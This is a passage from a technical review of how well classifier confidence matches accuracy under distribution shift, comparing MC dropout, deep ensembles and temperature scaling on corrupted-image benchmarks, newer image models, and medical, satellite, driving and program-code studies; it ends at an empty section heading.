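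Researchers still disagree about the cause of this overconfidence. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of variational networks on OOD inputs to approximations that make the posterior too narrow, rather than to Bayesian inference itself. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) criticizes the classical posterior for depending only on the training data, and proposes a prior that adapts to the new inputs. Both views can be right, since a posterior can be too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. The curve experiments support the first view, because fuller inference restored the missing uncertainty in the gap. The HMC results suggest that fuller inference is unlikely to fix the problem for damaged images, where changing the prior or using the new inputs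 helped more than improving inference under the usual prior.

### What small problems cannot show

The curve-fitting experiments measure the width of the uncertainty band around a predicted number, which doesn't determine how far a classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy. How much predictions vary between dropout passes on an unfamiliar image also depends on the network's learned features, which have no counterpart in a problem with one or two inputs.

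For large networks, the reference is less reliable. Even with the computing power Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had, separate HMC runs did not fully agree on the weights, although their predictions mostly matched. To keep the Bayesian calculation clean, the researchers also avoided data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image, and they trained on only 40,960 images. Their single network was therefore much less accurate than a normally trained one, and it may also behave differently on damaged images. A practitioner with a large network can't compute the exact posterior to see how far dropout departs from it, and has to compare confidence with accuracy on labelled examples of the shift.

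## Benchmarks on deliberately corrupted data

Labelled examples of a real shift can be hard to get, so researchers often corrupt a test set whose labels they already know. They train and tune a classifier on clean images, then run it unchanged on copies of the test images with added blur, noise, fog or other damage, usually at five levels of severity. Blurring a picture of a ship doesn't change its label, so they can measure accuracy, ECE and the Brier score at each level. Every level contains the same photographs, so a rise in ECE must come from the damage and not from harder subjects.

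Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the standard collections of corrupted images in 2019, among them CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Most studies use 15 types of corruption from them, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Difficulty rises unevenly with severity level. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, Gaussian noise clearly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3, but shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, did so only from level 4.

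### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues used this design to compare seven ways of getting a confidence score. They tested plain softmax, temperature scaling, MC dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and two methods that made only the last layer random, one with dropout and the other with variational inference. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of corruption at five levels, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The networks had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and MC dropout averaged predictions over 128 forward passes per image.

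The training settings for CIFAR-10, including the dropout rate, were chosen by log-probability on held-out clean images, so the damaged images did not influence the choice. The table shows the median over the 80 damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median Brier score | Upper-quartile Brier score |
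|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.572 |

The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, which would limit it to 0.2 for ten classes. Some scores in the table are higher, so the table must report the score without that division.

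At the median, temperature scaling, MC dropout and the ensemble all removed most of the calibration error of plain softmax. The methods differed more under heavier corruption. At the upper quartile, the ensemble cut ECE by 62%, MC dropout by 40% and temperature scaling by 38%. MC dropout was hardly better calibrated than temperature scaling on the worst images, although it needs many forward passes. It did have a better Brier score. Averaging passes can change the predicted class, which temperature scaling never does.

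The ensemble's median ECE was slightly higher than MC dropout's. The difference was larger under mild damage, with lower-quartile values of 0.031 for the ensemble and 0.021 for MC dropout. This is probably because ten separately trained networks disagree a little even about easy images, which can push the averaged confidence below the accuracy, although the same disagreement helps once accuracy falls.

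An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights, and Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone explained its results. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. On moderately and heavily corrupted data, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller ones. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

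The plain softmax and MC dropout networks differ in their weights as well as in the number of passes, because the dropout network was trained with units switched off and the plain CIFAR-10 network was not. Isolating the effect of averaging would also require running the dropout-trained network once with every unit on. Ovadia and colleagues saw results improve as they increased the number of passes, which suggests that averaging accounted for at least part of the benefit.

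### Better ECE and a worse Brier score on ImageNet

Compared with plain softmax on ImageNet, MC dropout cut median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but worsened the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754. At the upper quartile, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.109, while the Brier score rose from 0.914 to 0.922. MC dropout also gave the correct classes a lower average log-probability.

A classifier can have a better ECE than another but a worse Brier score. Suppose two imaginary classifiers each choose between two classes on 100 corrupted images. The first gives 50 images a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 of them right, then gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 25 right. Its ECE is 0.075 and its Brier score is 0.35. The second gives every image a confidence of 0.68 and gets 68 right. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.44 because its confidence is the same for easy and hard images.

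Both ImageNet networks were scored against the same labels, and the dropout network was better calibrated. Its worse Brier score therefore points to lower resolution, the part of the score that measures how well a network tells images apart. Switching units off probably removed information the network needed to distinguish 1,000 classes. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the training settings for every dataset except ImageNet, so another dropout rate might have done less harm.

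Temperature scaling improved both measures slightly, to a median ECE of 0.072 and a median Brier score of 0.726. The ensemble improved both much more, to 0.032 and 0.667. On these images, MC dropout's average confidence matched its accuracy clearly better than plain softmax's did, but its probabilities for individual images were slightly worse overall.

### Advertisements, digits and text

The advertising experiment used 37 million records from the company Criteo. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, and they raised that probability to make the shift more severe.

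Temperature scaling worsened the Brier score here and raised median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and upper-quartile ECE from 0.135 to 0.149. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this. If a network is slightly underconfident on clean records, temperature scaling makes it more confident everywhere, including on the randomised records where it is already overconfident. These networks saw the training data only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise the labels and inflate their logits.

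MC dropout had the lowest ECE, with a median of 0.085 against 0.100 for the ensemble. The ensemble had a better Brier score than MC dropout until the researchers randomised more than about 60% of the values. Since about a quarter of the records are clicks, a program that always predicts a 25% chance of a click has a Brier score of about 0.375. The median scores for plain softmax (0.385) and temperature scaling (0.391) were worse than this, and those for MC dropout (0.373) and the ensemble (0.366) were only slightly better.

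Variational inference did best on handwritten digits that the researchers rotated or shifted sideways. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but under heavy shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin and was much less often confidently wrong. These gains did not carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-10 it fell behind the ensemble, even after the researchers redesigned the network and carefully tuned its starting weights. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on the advertising data its ECE was 0.254.

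Two further experiments, on text and bacterial DNA, used inputs from unknown classes instead of corrupted inputs. The ensemble did best in both, but it was still badly overconfident on the DNA test, which mixed sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Fewer than 65% of the predictions it made at a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

### Dropout on the last layer alone

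Last-layer dropout runs the rest of the network only once, but in the 2019 comparison it gave little or no protection against overconfidence. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was slightly higher than plain softmax's at both the median and the upper quartile. On the advertising data, the median ECE was 0.100 for last-layer dropout and 0.097 for plain softmax. On unfamiliar text, last-layer dropout made more confident mistakes than plain softmax.

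ImageNet was a partial exception. Median ECE on shifted images was 0.071 with last-layer dropout and 0.102 with plain softmax, although Ovadia and colleagues describe dropout as the worse of the two. Temperature scaling achieved about the same ECE as dropout with a single pass.

The weak results make sense because last-layer dropout, like a Bayesian last layer, starts from the same features on every pass. If blurring a picture of a cat produces the features of a dog, dropping a few of those features seldom changes the prediction. Dropout throughout the network also changes the features themselves, so predictions are more likely to differ between passes.

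### Newer comparisons with MC dropout

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the 2019 protocol with 18-layer networks trained from five random seeds. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 0.034 for a single network, 0.021 for MC dropout and 0.007 for a deep ensemble. At the highest level of corruption, these rose to 0.323, 0.251 and 0.206, so MC dropout removed less than a quarter of the single network's ECE. This was also its main limitation in 2019, when the methods ranked in the same order at the upper quartile.

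On the corrupted images, the single network was 55.8% accurate, MC dropout 57.8% and the ensemble 57.5%. If all three methods were overconfident at every level of confidence, adding ECE to accuracy gives their average confidence, which is about 88% for the single network, 83% for MC dropout and 78% for the ensemble. MC dropout would then still be about 83% confident on average while misclassifying more than two in five images.

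Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how much the passes disagreed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For MC dropout it rose from 0.022 on clean images to 0.088 on damaged ones. So dropout passes do disagree more on unfamiliar images, which the theory did not settle. But the ensemble's members disagreed about twice as much on the damaged images, with a divergence of 0.176. MC dropout was also no better than the single network at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

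Another comparison produced a different ranking. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed an alternative to dropout that never switches units off. On each pass, every unit randomly uses one of two activation functions, such as ReLU and a smoother curve called SiLU. They then averaged several passes, as in MC dropout, using five in most experiments.

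On clean CIFAR-10 images, random activations had an accuracy of 94.6% and an ECE of 0.009, compared with 93.5% and 0.011 for MC dropout and 94.9% and 0.009 for an ensemble of five networks. On MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes, MC dropout again had the lowest accuracy, at 64.7%, and the highest ECE, at 0.067. The ensemble had 70.5% and 0.039, and random activations had 66.9% and 0.031. On microscope images of tissue, however, random activations had an ECE of 0.037, about the same as MC dropout's 0.034 and twice the ensemble's 0.018.

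The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The last row of the table, which is not from their study, shows the scores of a program that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The last column is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, and lower is better.

| Noise level | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Average −log p |
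|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC dropout | 83.0% | 0.015 | 0.243 | 0.517 |
| 1 | Deep ensemble | 85.0% | 0.042 | 0.220 | 0.486 |
| 1 | Random activations | 84.0% | 0.040 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| 3 | MC dropout | 43.9% | 0.184 | 0.756 | 1.889 |
| 3 | Deep ensemble | 43.0% | 0.276 | 0.808 | 2.212 |
| 3 | Random activations | 43.1% | 0.202 | 0.767 | 2.165 |
| 5 | MC dropout | 17.2% | 0.263 | 1.012 | 3.548 |
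| 5 | Deep ensemble | 15.9% | 0.266 | 1.045 | 4.012 |
| 5 | Random activations | 17.0% | 0.162 | 1.085 | 2.980 |
| Any | Equal probabilities | 10.0% | 0 | 0.900 | 2.303 |

MC dropout beat the ensemble on all four measures at level 3. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues suggest that removing features acts as a regulariser that makes the network more robust to noise. If so, some of the advantage may come from training with dropout rather than from the repeated passes. Gaussian noise is only one of the 15 usual types of corruption, and it resembles the disturbance that dropout creates inside a network more than fog or blur does. The corruption results do not include the variation between training runs, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

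At the other two levels, the ranking depends on the measure. At level 1, MC dropout had the best ECE, random activations had the best Brier score, and the ensemble had the best log-probability. At level 5, random activations had the best ECE but the worst Brier score of the three. All three methods did worse at this level than assigning every class equal probability, on every measure except accuracy, so a ranking here mostly shows which method was least bad.

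Ovadia and colleagues warned that scoring by log-probability can overweight very small probabilities. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001, that prediction adds 9.2 to the total negative log-probability, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The Brier score treats the two almost alike, so a method that avoids extreme probabilities can look much better on one measure than on the other.

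*The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares ten MC dropout passes with ensembles of four networks for detecting heart murmurs in heartbeat recordings with added noise. Which method was better calibrated depended on the type of network. The ensemble had the lower average ECE with one type (0.314 against 0.328), and MC dropout had the lower average with the other (0.210 against 0.222). Both rankings held for all four kinds of noise and every level of severity, but the differences between the methods were small compared with the calibration error that remained.

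*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports results for ensembles, but not for MC dropout, with a pretrained image model on ImageNet-C. As the corruption became more severe, the ECE of a single network rose from 4% to 10%, while the ECE of a four-member ensemble stayed at about 1–2%.

The 2019 ordering has therefore held in part. Plain softmax still comes last where researchers included it, and ensembles usually come first, but MC dropout sometimes beats them, as it already did on the advertising data. The comparison between MC dropout and temperature scaling is harder to update because Zamyatin and colleagues and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues did not test temperature scaling on damaged images, and the main newer study that did left out MC dropout.

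### Temperature scaling on damaged images

Temperature scaling still works well on clean data. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that it cut average ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.096 to 0.028. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, fitted temperatures on validation images and applied them to seven shifted test sets. The first three contain artificially damaged images, and their results are averaged over all types and levels of damage. The next three contain real shifts, one in hospital, one in camera location, and one in region and date. For the last, the networks were trained on three visual styles, such as clip art and photographs, and tested on a fourth.

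| Test set | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1% | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.4% | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3% | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | 86.8% | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| iWildCam, animals | 77.5% | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 52.3% | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| Office-Home, unseen style | 34.2% | 0.365 | 0.151 |

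Temperature scaling helped on six of the seven test sets, but it raised ECE by 0.10 on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images. ECE rose even more, from 0.154 to 0.476, for a network trained with focal loss, which discourages high confidence during training. That network was right on only 22% of the images, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.22. The temperature therefore almost certainly raised confidence, as it probably did in the advertising experiment. Confidence that seems too low on clean images may be about right for corrupted ones.

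### Changing the training instead

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the overconfidence to the later stages of training. A 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds had its lowest ECE on validation images at about round 60. Its ECE then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. This matches the earlier account that training keeps raising confidence after a network has fitted its labels.

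Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration keeps a frozen copy of the network from early in training, then adds two penalties in a new round of training. One grows as the network's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The other pulls them towards probabilities based on how close an image's early features are to the average features of each class. On clean images, the method lowered ECE from 0.034 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.092 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100. With a copy from late in training, ECE fell only to 0.021 and 0.062, which supports the idea that the early stage matters.

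Xie and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. At every level of corruption, their method had a lower ECE than most of the other training methods they compared. This is a counterexample to the general pattern in the 2019 study, where better calibration on clean images did not usually lead to better calibration on corrupted ones. The image experiments did not include MC dropout, so they cannot show whether it is better under shift than Xie and colleagues' method.

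Zhang and colleagues also changed the training by removing fine detail from some of the images, much as strong JPEG compression does, and blocking any update that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images. ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.090 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.412 to 0.085 on CIFAR-100-C, in both cases further than with temperature scaling alone. These tests include JPEG-compressed images, so their similarity to the filtered training images may have helped a little.

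### How far artificial damage stands in for real shift

A method can do well on artificially corrupted data and badly on real shifts. Zhang and colleagues found this with AugMix, which trains networks on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix raised accuracy from 74.1% to 82.5% and cut ECE from 0.235 to 0.110. On tissue images from a new hospital, it lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 71.0% and raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.170. On animal photographs from new camera locations, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 49.1%. The researchers used AugMix's default settings, so better tuning might have reduced these losses, but training on distorted images apparently did not prepare the networks for new hospitals or cameras.

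Temperature scaling, by contrast, worked better on the three real shifts than on two of the three artificial ones. This may depend on how much harder the test images were than the validation images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with variants of the researchers' method were about 95% accurate on clean images and 75% on damaged ones. On the tissue images, their accuracy fell only from about 91% in validation to between 87% and 89% in testing. On the animal photographs, the validation images were harder than the test images, so a temperature fitted on them did not have to allow for a further loss of accuracy. These results show that artificial damage can exaggerate a method's failure when the available validation data already contain some of the real shift, though they do not show that real shifts are generally mild.

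*SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption that severe often hides the object. Low accuracy on such images is therefore little evidence of what the network failed to learn. Overconfidence at this level is still a fault, but it occurs on images that a person might refuse to label.

The usual averages also give every type of damage the same weight. Suppose one method has an ECE of 0.05 under blur and 0.25 under noise, while another has 0.12 under both. The second has the better average, 0.12 against 0.15, but the first is better for a camera that often loses focus and rarely produces noise. To choose between them, the user needs to know which kinds of damage the camera produces, and a standard benchmark can't provide that.

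## Studies of newer image models and of real applications

Many of the networks in those benchmarks were convolutional designs already common in 2019. Some newer image models, by contrast, are underconfident on familiar images. Distribution shift still pushes them towards overconfidence, so at first their confidence moves closer to their accuracy. This advantage seems to depend on training with huge numbers of similar pictures, and it did not carry over to medical images.

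### Newer models on shifted versions of ImageNet

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. The best calibrated included models without convolutions, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Damaging the images still raised ECE, but more slowly for these models than for the others. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted ones.

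The models that were best calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no reliable link, but they compared ways of correcting a given network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different network designs. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between designs. For one convolutional network, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left ECE after temperature scaling at about 0.018.

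Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated the comparison with later models in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found that the trend had not continued. They tested three newer families (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of these versions had artificial damage of 19 kinds, each at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected pictures, and ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet had misclassified.

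On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models' calibration error was mostly underconfidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy.

On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. As artificial damage to the images became more severe, ECE also fell for the newer models and rose for the older ones, although every model lost accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same. The ImageNet-A comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, since its photographs were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

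### How shift can improve calibration

Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models of both generations, as the standard account predicts. ECE can obscure this shared effect because the same change can raise ECE in one model and lower it in another. The table illustrates this with two hypothetical models, each with a gap between confidence and accuracy that has the same sign at every level of confidence.

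| Model and images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, familiar | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| Older, shifted | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| Newer, familiar | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Newer, shifted | 0.77 | 0.71 | −0.06 | 0.06 |

The signed gap rises in both models, but in the newer one it rises towards zero. A large enough shift would take it past zero and make ECE grow again. In the experiments, most of the newer models were roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident under heavy shift, but ConvNeXt stayed underconfident. The signed gap moved less in the newer models than in the older ones, so a lower starting point explains only part of the difference.

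Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer models are underconfident, but they list network design, the scale of pretraining, and training methods such as data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, would plausibly have this effect. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with 1 − λ + λ/C, where C is the number of classes. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001, so making the logits ever larger no longer keeps lowering the loss, and the trained network can be right more often than its confidence implies.

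### Why temperature scaling backfired

Temperature scaling worked very well on the newer models when the images were familiar. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. But correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which also raises confidence on shifted data, as it did in the advertising experiment. This increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

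Suppose a two-class classifier gets 86% of its familiar images right at a constant confidence of 0.77. A temperature of 0.67 raises the confidence to 0.86, matching the accuracy. Heavy damage to the images then lowers accuracy to 60%. The corrected confidence is now 0.68, which is 0.08 too high, whereas the uncorrected confidence would have been 0.62, only 0.02 too high.

Correction worsened EVA's ECE even on ImageNetV2, a fairly mild shift. It still helped ConvNeXt there, but not on ImageNet-A. More flexible corrections, which fit a curve instead of a single number, beat temperature scaling on familiar images but lost most of their advantage under heavy shift. The corrected newer models still had lower ECE than the corrected older ones, so correction hurt them only relative to their own uncorrected scores.

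Hekler and colleagues did not test MC dropout, but it could make a model underconfident, because averaging passes that disagree tends to lower confidence. If it lowered the example classifier's confidence on familiar images from 0.77 to 0.73, the gap between confidence and accuracy would widen from 0.09 to 0.13. A temperature fitted to the averaged outputs could correct this, but it would also raise confidence on shifted images.

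In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles were better calibrated under shift when each network's confidence was corrected before averaging rather than after. One likely reason is that averaging corrected networks lowers their confidence again wherever they disagree, which leaves some underconfidence to offset the effect of shift. Consistent with this, they report that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

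### From web pictures to medical images

Hekler and colleagues next retrained four of the model families, ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and ViT, on medical images. The four datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. All the models had been pretrained on ImageNet or larger collections of web images, as is usual when medical data are scarce.

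The ranking changed, with the two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, regardless of generation. The researchers then damaged the skin photographs in 15 ways, some specific to the field, such as black corners or writing on the image. ECE now rose with the error rate in every family, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, but shift no longer improved its calibration.

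Because the model designs were the same as before, Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier advantage to training, especially pretraining on vast numbers of pictures similar to the test images. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one medical dataset with artificially damaged images. It also differs in emphasis from Minderer's finding, on ordinary ImageNet pictures, that more pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration.

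Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts by training 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, in which the test images came from different scanners, patient groups, places or staining methods than the training images. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Pretraining on web images therefore improves calibration in medicine, even if it doesn't reproduce the behaviour of newer models on ImageNet.

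Averaging several networks improved calibration whatever other correction was used, and it worked best with pretrained models. For a single network, the best remedy was to add a few images unrelated to the task (here, photographs of textures) to the data used to fit the temperature or other correction. Recent methods designed specifically for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. The study left out Bayesian methods, so it has no results for MC dropout.

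### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining on similar images did not protect satellite encoders against distribution shift. Lehmann and colleagues added simulated cloud and shadow at five levels, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth. At the third level, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

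Temperature scaling had no useful effect on the satellite-trained encoders and raised the ECE of the photograph-trained ones from 0.241 to 0.251. Ensembles gave only a partial improvement, and not in every case. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Each ensemble consisted of five separately trained final layers on one shared encoder, so it had the same weakness as last-layer dropout, and its members' predictions were less likely to differ than those of five complete networks.

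Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process came closest to fixing the problem. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues did not test MC dropout.

Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for a person to check raised accuracy on the rest when the images were clear. The benefit shrank to almost nothing as the damage to the images increased, and for a few encoders the remaining predictions became slightly less accurate than the full set. Confidence therefore no longer ranked the images usefully, and rescaling it with a single temperature could not have fixed this.

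The cause may lie in the encoders' internal features. On a similarity scale where 1 means that damage leaves the arrangement of the features unchanged, satellite-trained encoders scored about 0.82 and photograph-trained ones 0.61. Yet the satellite-trained encoders lost just as much accuracy, and they made more than twice as many confident mistakes on images whose features had moved a long way (14% of images against 6%). If cloud barely changes the features, the final layer receives nearly the same input and its confidence will probably stay high. This is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest such mistakes. The photograph-trained encoders may also have had an advantage because their training often included blurred and recoloured pictures.

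### Driving scenes

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested MC dropout on road scenes in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, with mixed results. They cut single objects out of street photographs, mostly from US cities, and trained networks to name each object and draw a box around it. They then tested the networks on photographs from Germany and from snowy roads in Canada, on simulated rain and fog, and on corner cases such as concrete mixers and seated pedestrians.

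The table shows results for naming objects with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three networks tested. MC dropout used 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.05, and the ensemble had five networks. The German, Canadian and corner-case sets contain only pedestrians and vehicles, so each row is best read by itself.

| Test images | Accuracy, plain | ECE, plain | ECE, MC dropout | ECE, ensemble | Brier, plain | Brier, MC dropout | Brier, ensemble |
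|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.8% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| Germany | 96.5% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Canada, snow and rain | 92.8% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| Corner cases | 89.5% | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.136 |
| Light fog | 91.2% | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Light rain | 85.0% | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
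| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.217 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.371 | 0.388 | 0.306 |

MC dropout had a lower ECE than the plain network on four of the seven shifted sets and a higher ECE on the other three. It did worst on the corner cases, where accuracy also fell from 89.5% to 85.4%, a difference of about 18 images in a set of only 438. The ensemble improved both ECE and the Brier score on every shifted set.

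The plain network was also surprisingly well calibrated. In heavy rain its accuracy fell by 22 points, but its ECE rose only from 0.011 to 0.032, so its confidence must have fallen almost as much. This may be partly because nearly 1,900 of the roughly 25,000 training photographs showed rain and a similar number showed snow. With so little overconfidence to remove, MC dropout could improve calibration only slightly.

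The plain network gave no uncertainty estimates for the boxes it drew, so Diet and colleagues compared only MC dropout and the ensemble on this task. They adapted ECE to check how often the true edges of the box fell within the predicted ranges. On familiar images, the error was 0.171 for MC dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. MC dropout also had the lower error on every shifted set except heavy rain, where its error was 0.296 and the ensemble's was 0.281. The ensemble usually placed the boxes more accurately, even though its uncertainty estimates were worse on most sets.

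Both errors are large. The two methods appear to have measured uncertainty only by the spread between predictions, without the constant noise term in Gal and Ghahramani's formula. Adding a noise term might have improved both methods and changed how they compare.

Diet and colleagues also tried dropout in only part of the network. For naming objects, a single dropout layer right after the feature extractor worked best, except on corner cases, where dropout just before the output gave higher accuracy. For drawing bounding boxes, the same placement after the feature extractor made the uncertainty estimates clearly worse. The 2019 finding that last-layer dropout hardly helps therefore doesn't hold for every task. Choosing where to put dropout requires some idea of the shift to expect.

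### Program code

Shift in program code comes from new versions, projects and authors. Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, studied all three with Java files from seven large open-source projects. They tested two networks. One predicted the name of a method (a named block of code) from its contents, and the other filled in missing code. Each network lost less than 3% of its accuracy on new versions. Moving to another project could reduce accuracy far more. In one case, accuracy at naming methods fell from 55% to 28%.

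Li and colleagues mainly measured how well each score ranks inputs, using AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing. The ranges in the table cover three pairs of projects. The first two rows show how well a score separates right from wrong answers on the project used for training. The other two show how well it separates that project's files from those of a new one.

| Task | What the score should separate | Softmax confidence | MC dropout |
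|---|---|---|---|
| Naming methods | Right and wrong answers | 61–82% | 87–90% |
| Completing code | Right and wrong answers | 84–86% | 50% |
| Naming methods | Familiar and new project | 49–62% | 54–68% |
| Completing code | Familiar and new project | 56–59% | 50% |

MC dropout was clearly better for naming methods but useless for completing code. Li and colleagues attribute this to the completion network having a single fully connected layer, whereas the naming network has several layers whose outputs can differ. Another likely cause is that, according to their list of settings, the naming network was trained with dropout at a rate of 0.5 and the completion network without it. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation covers only networks trained with dropout. Switching off half the units of a network that wasn't trained to work without them may produce noise unrelated to the input.

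Temperature scaling also performed badly on the method-naming task. On one project, it lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 79% to 52%. On the new projects, nearly all the scaled confidences were close to zero, although the network was still right at least 20% of the time, which suggests that the fitting had failed. The study is therefore a poor test of how MC dropout compares with a well-fitted temperature.

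Even the better scores rarely detected code from a new project. Files in the same language share most of their keywords and structure, so this shift is harder to detect than a change from animal photographs to house numbers. The problem persists in more recent code models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), softmax confidence had an AUROC between 52% and 57% on classification tasks with five pretrained models, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A score based on distances between internal features reached 57% to 62%.

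### Medical screening

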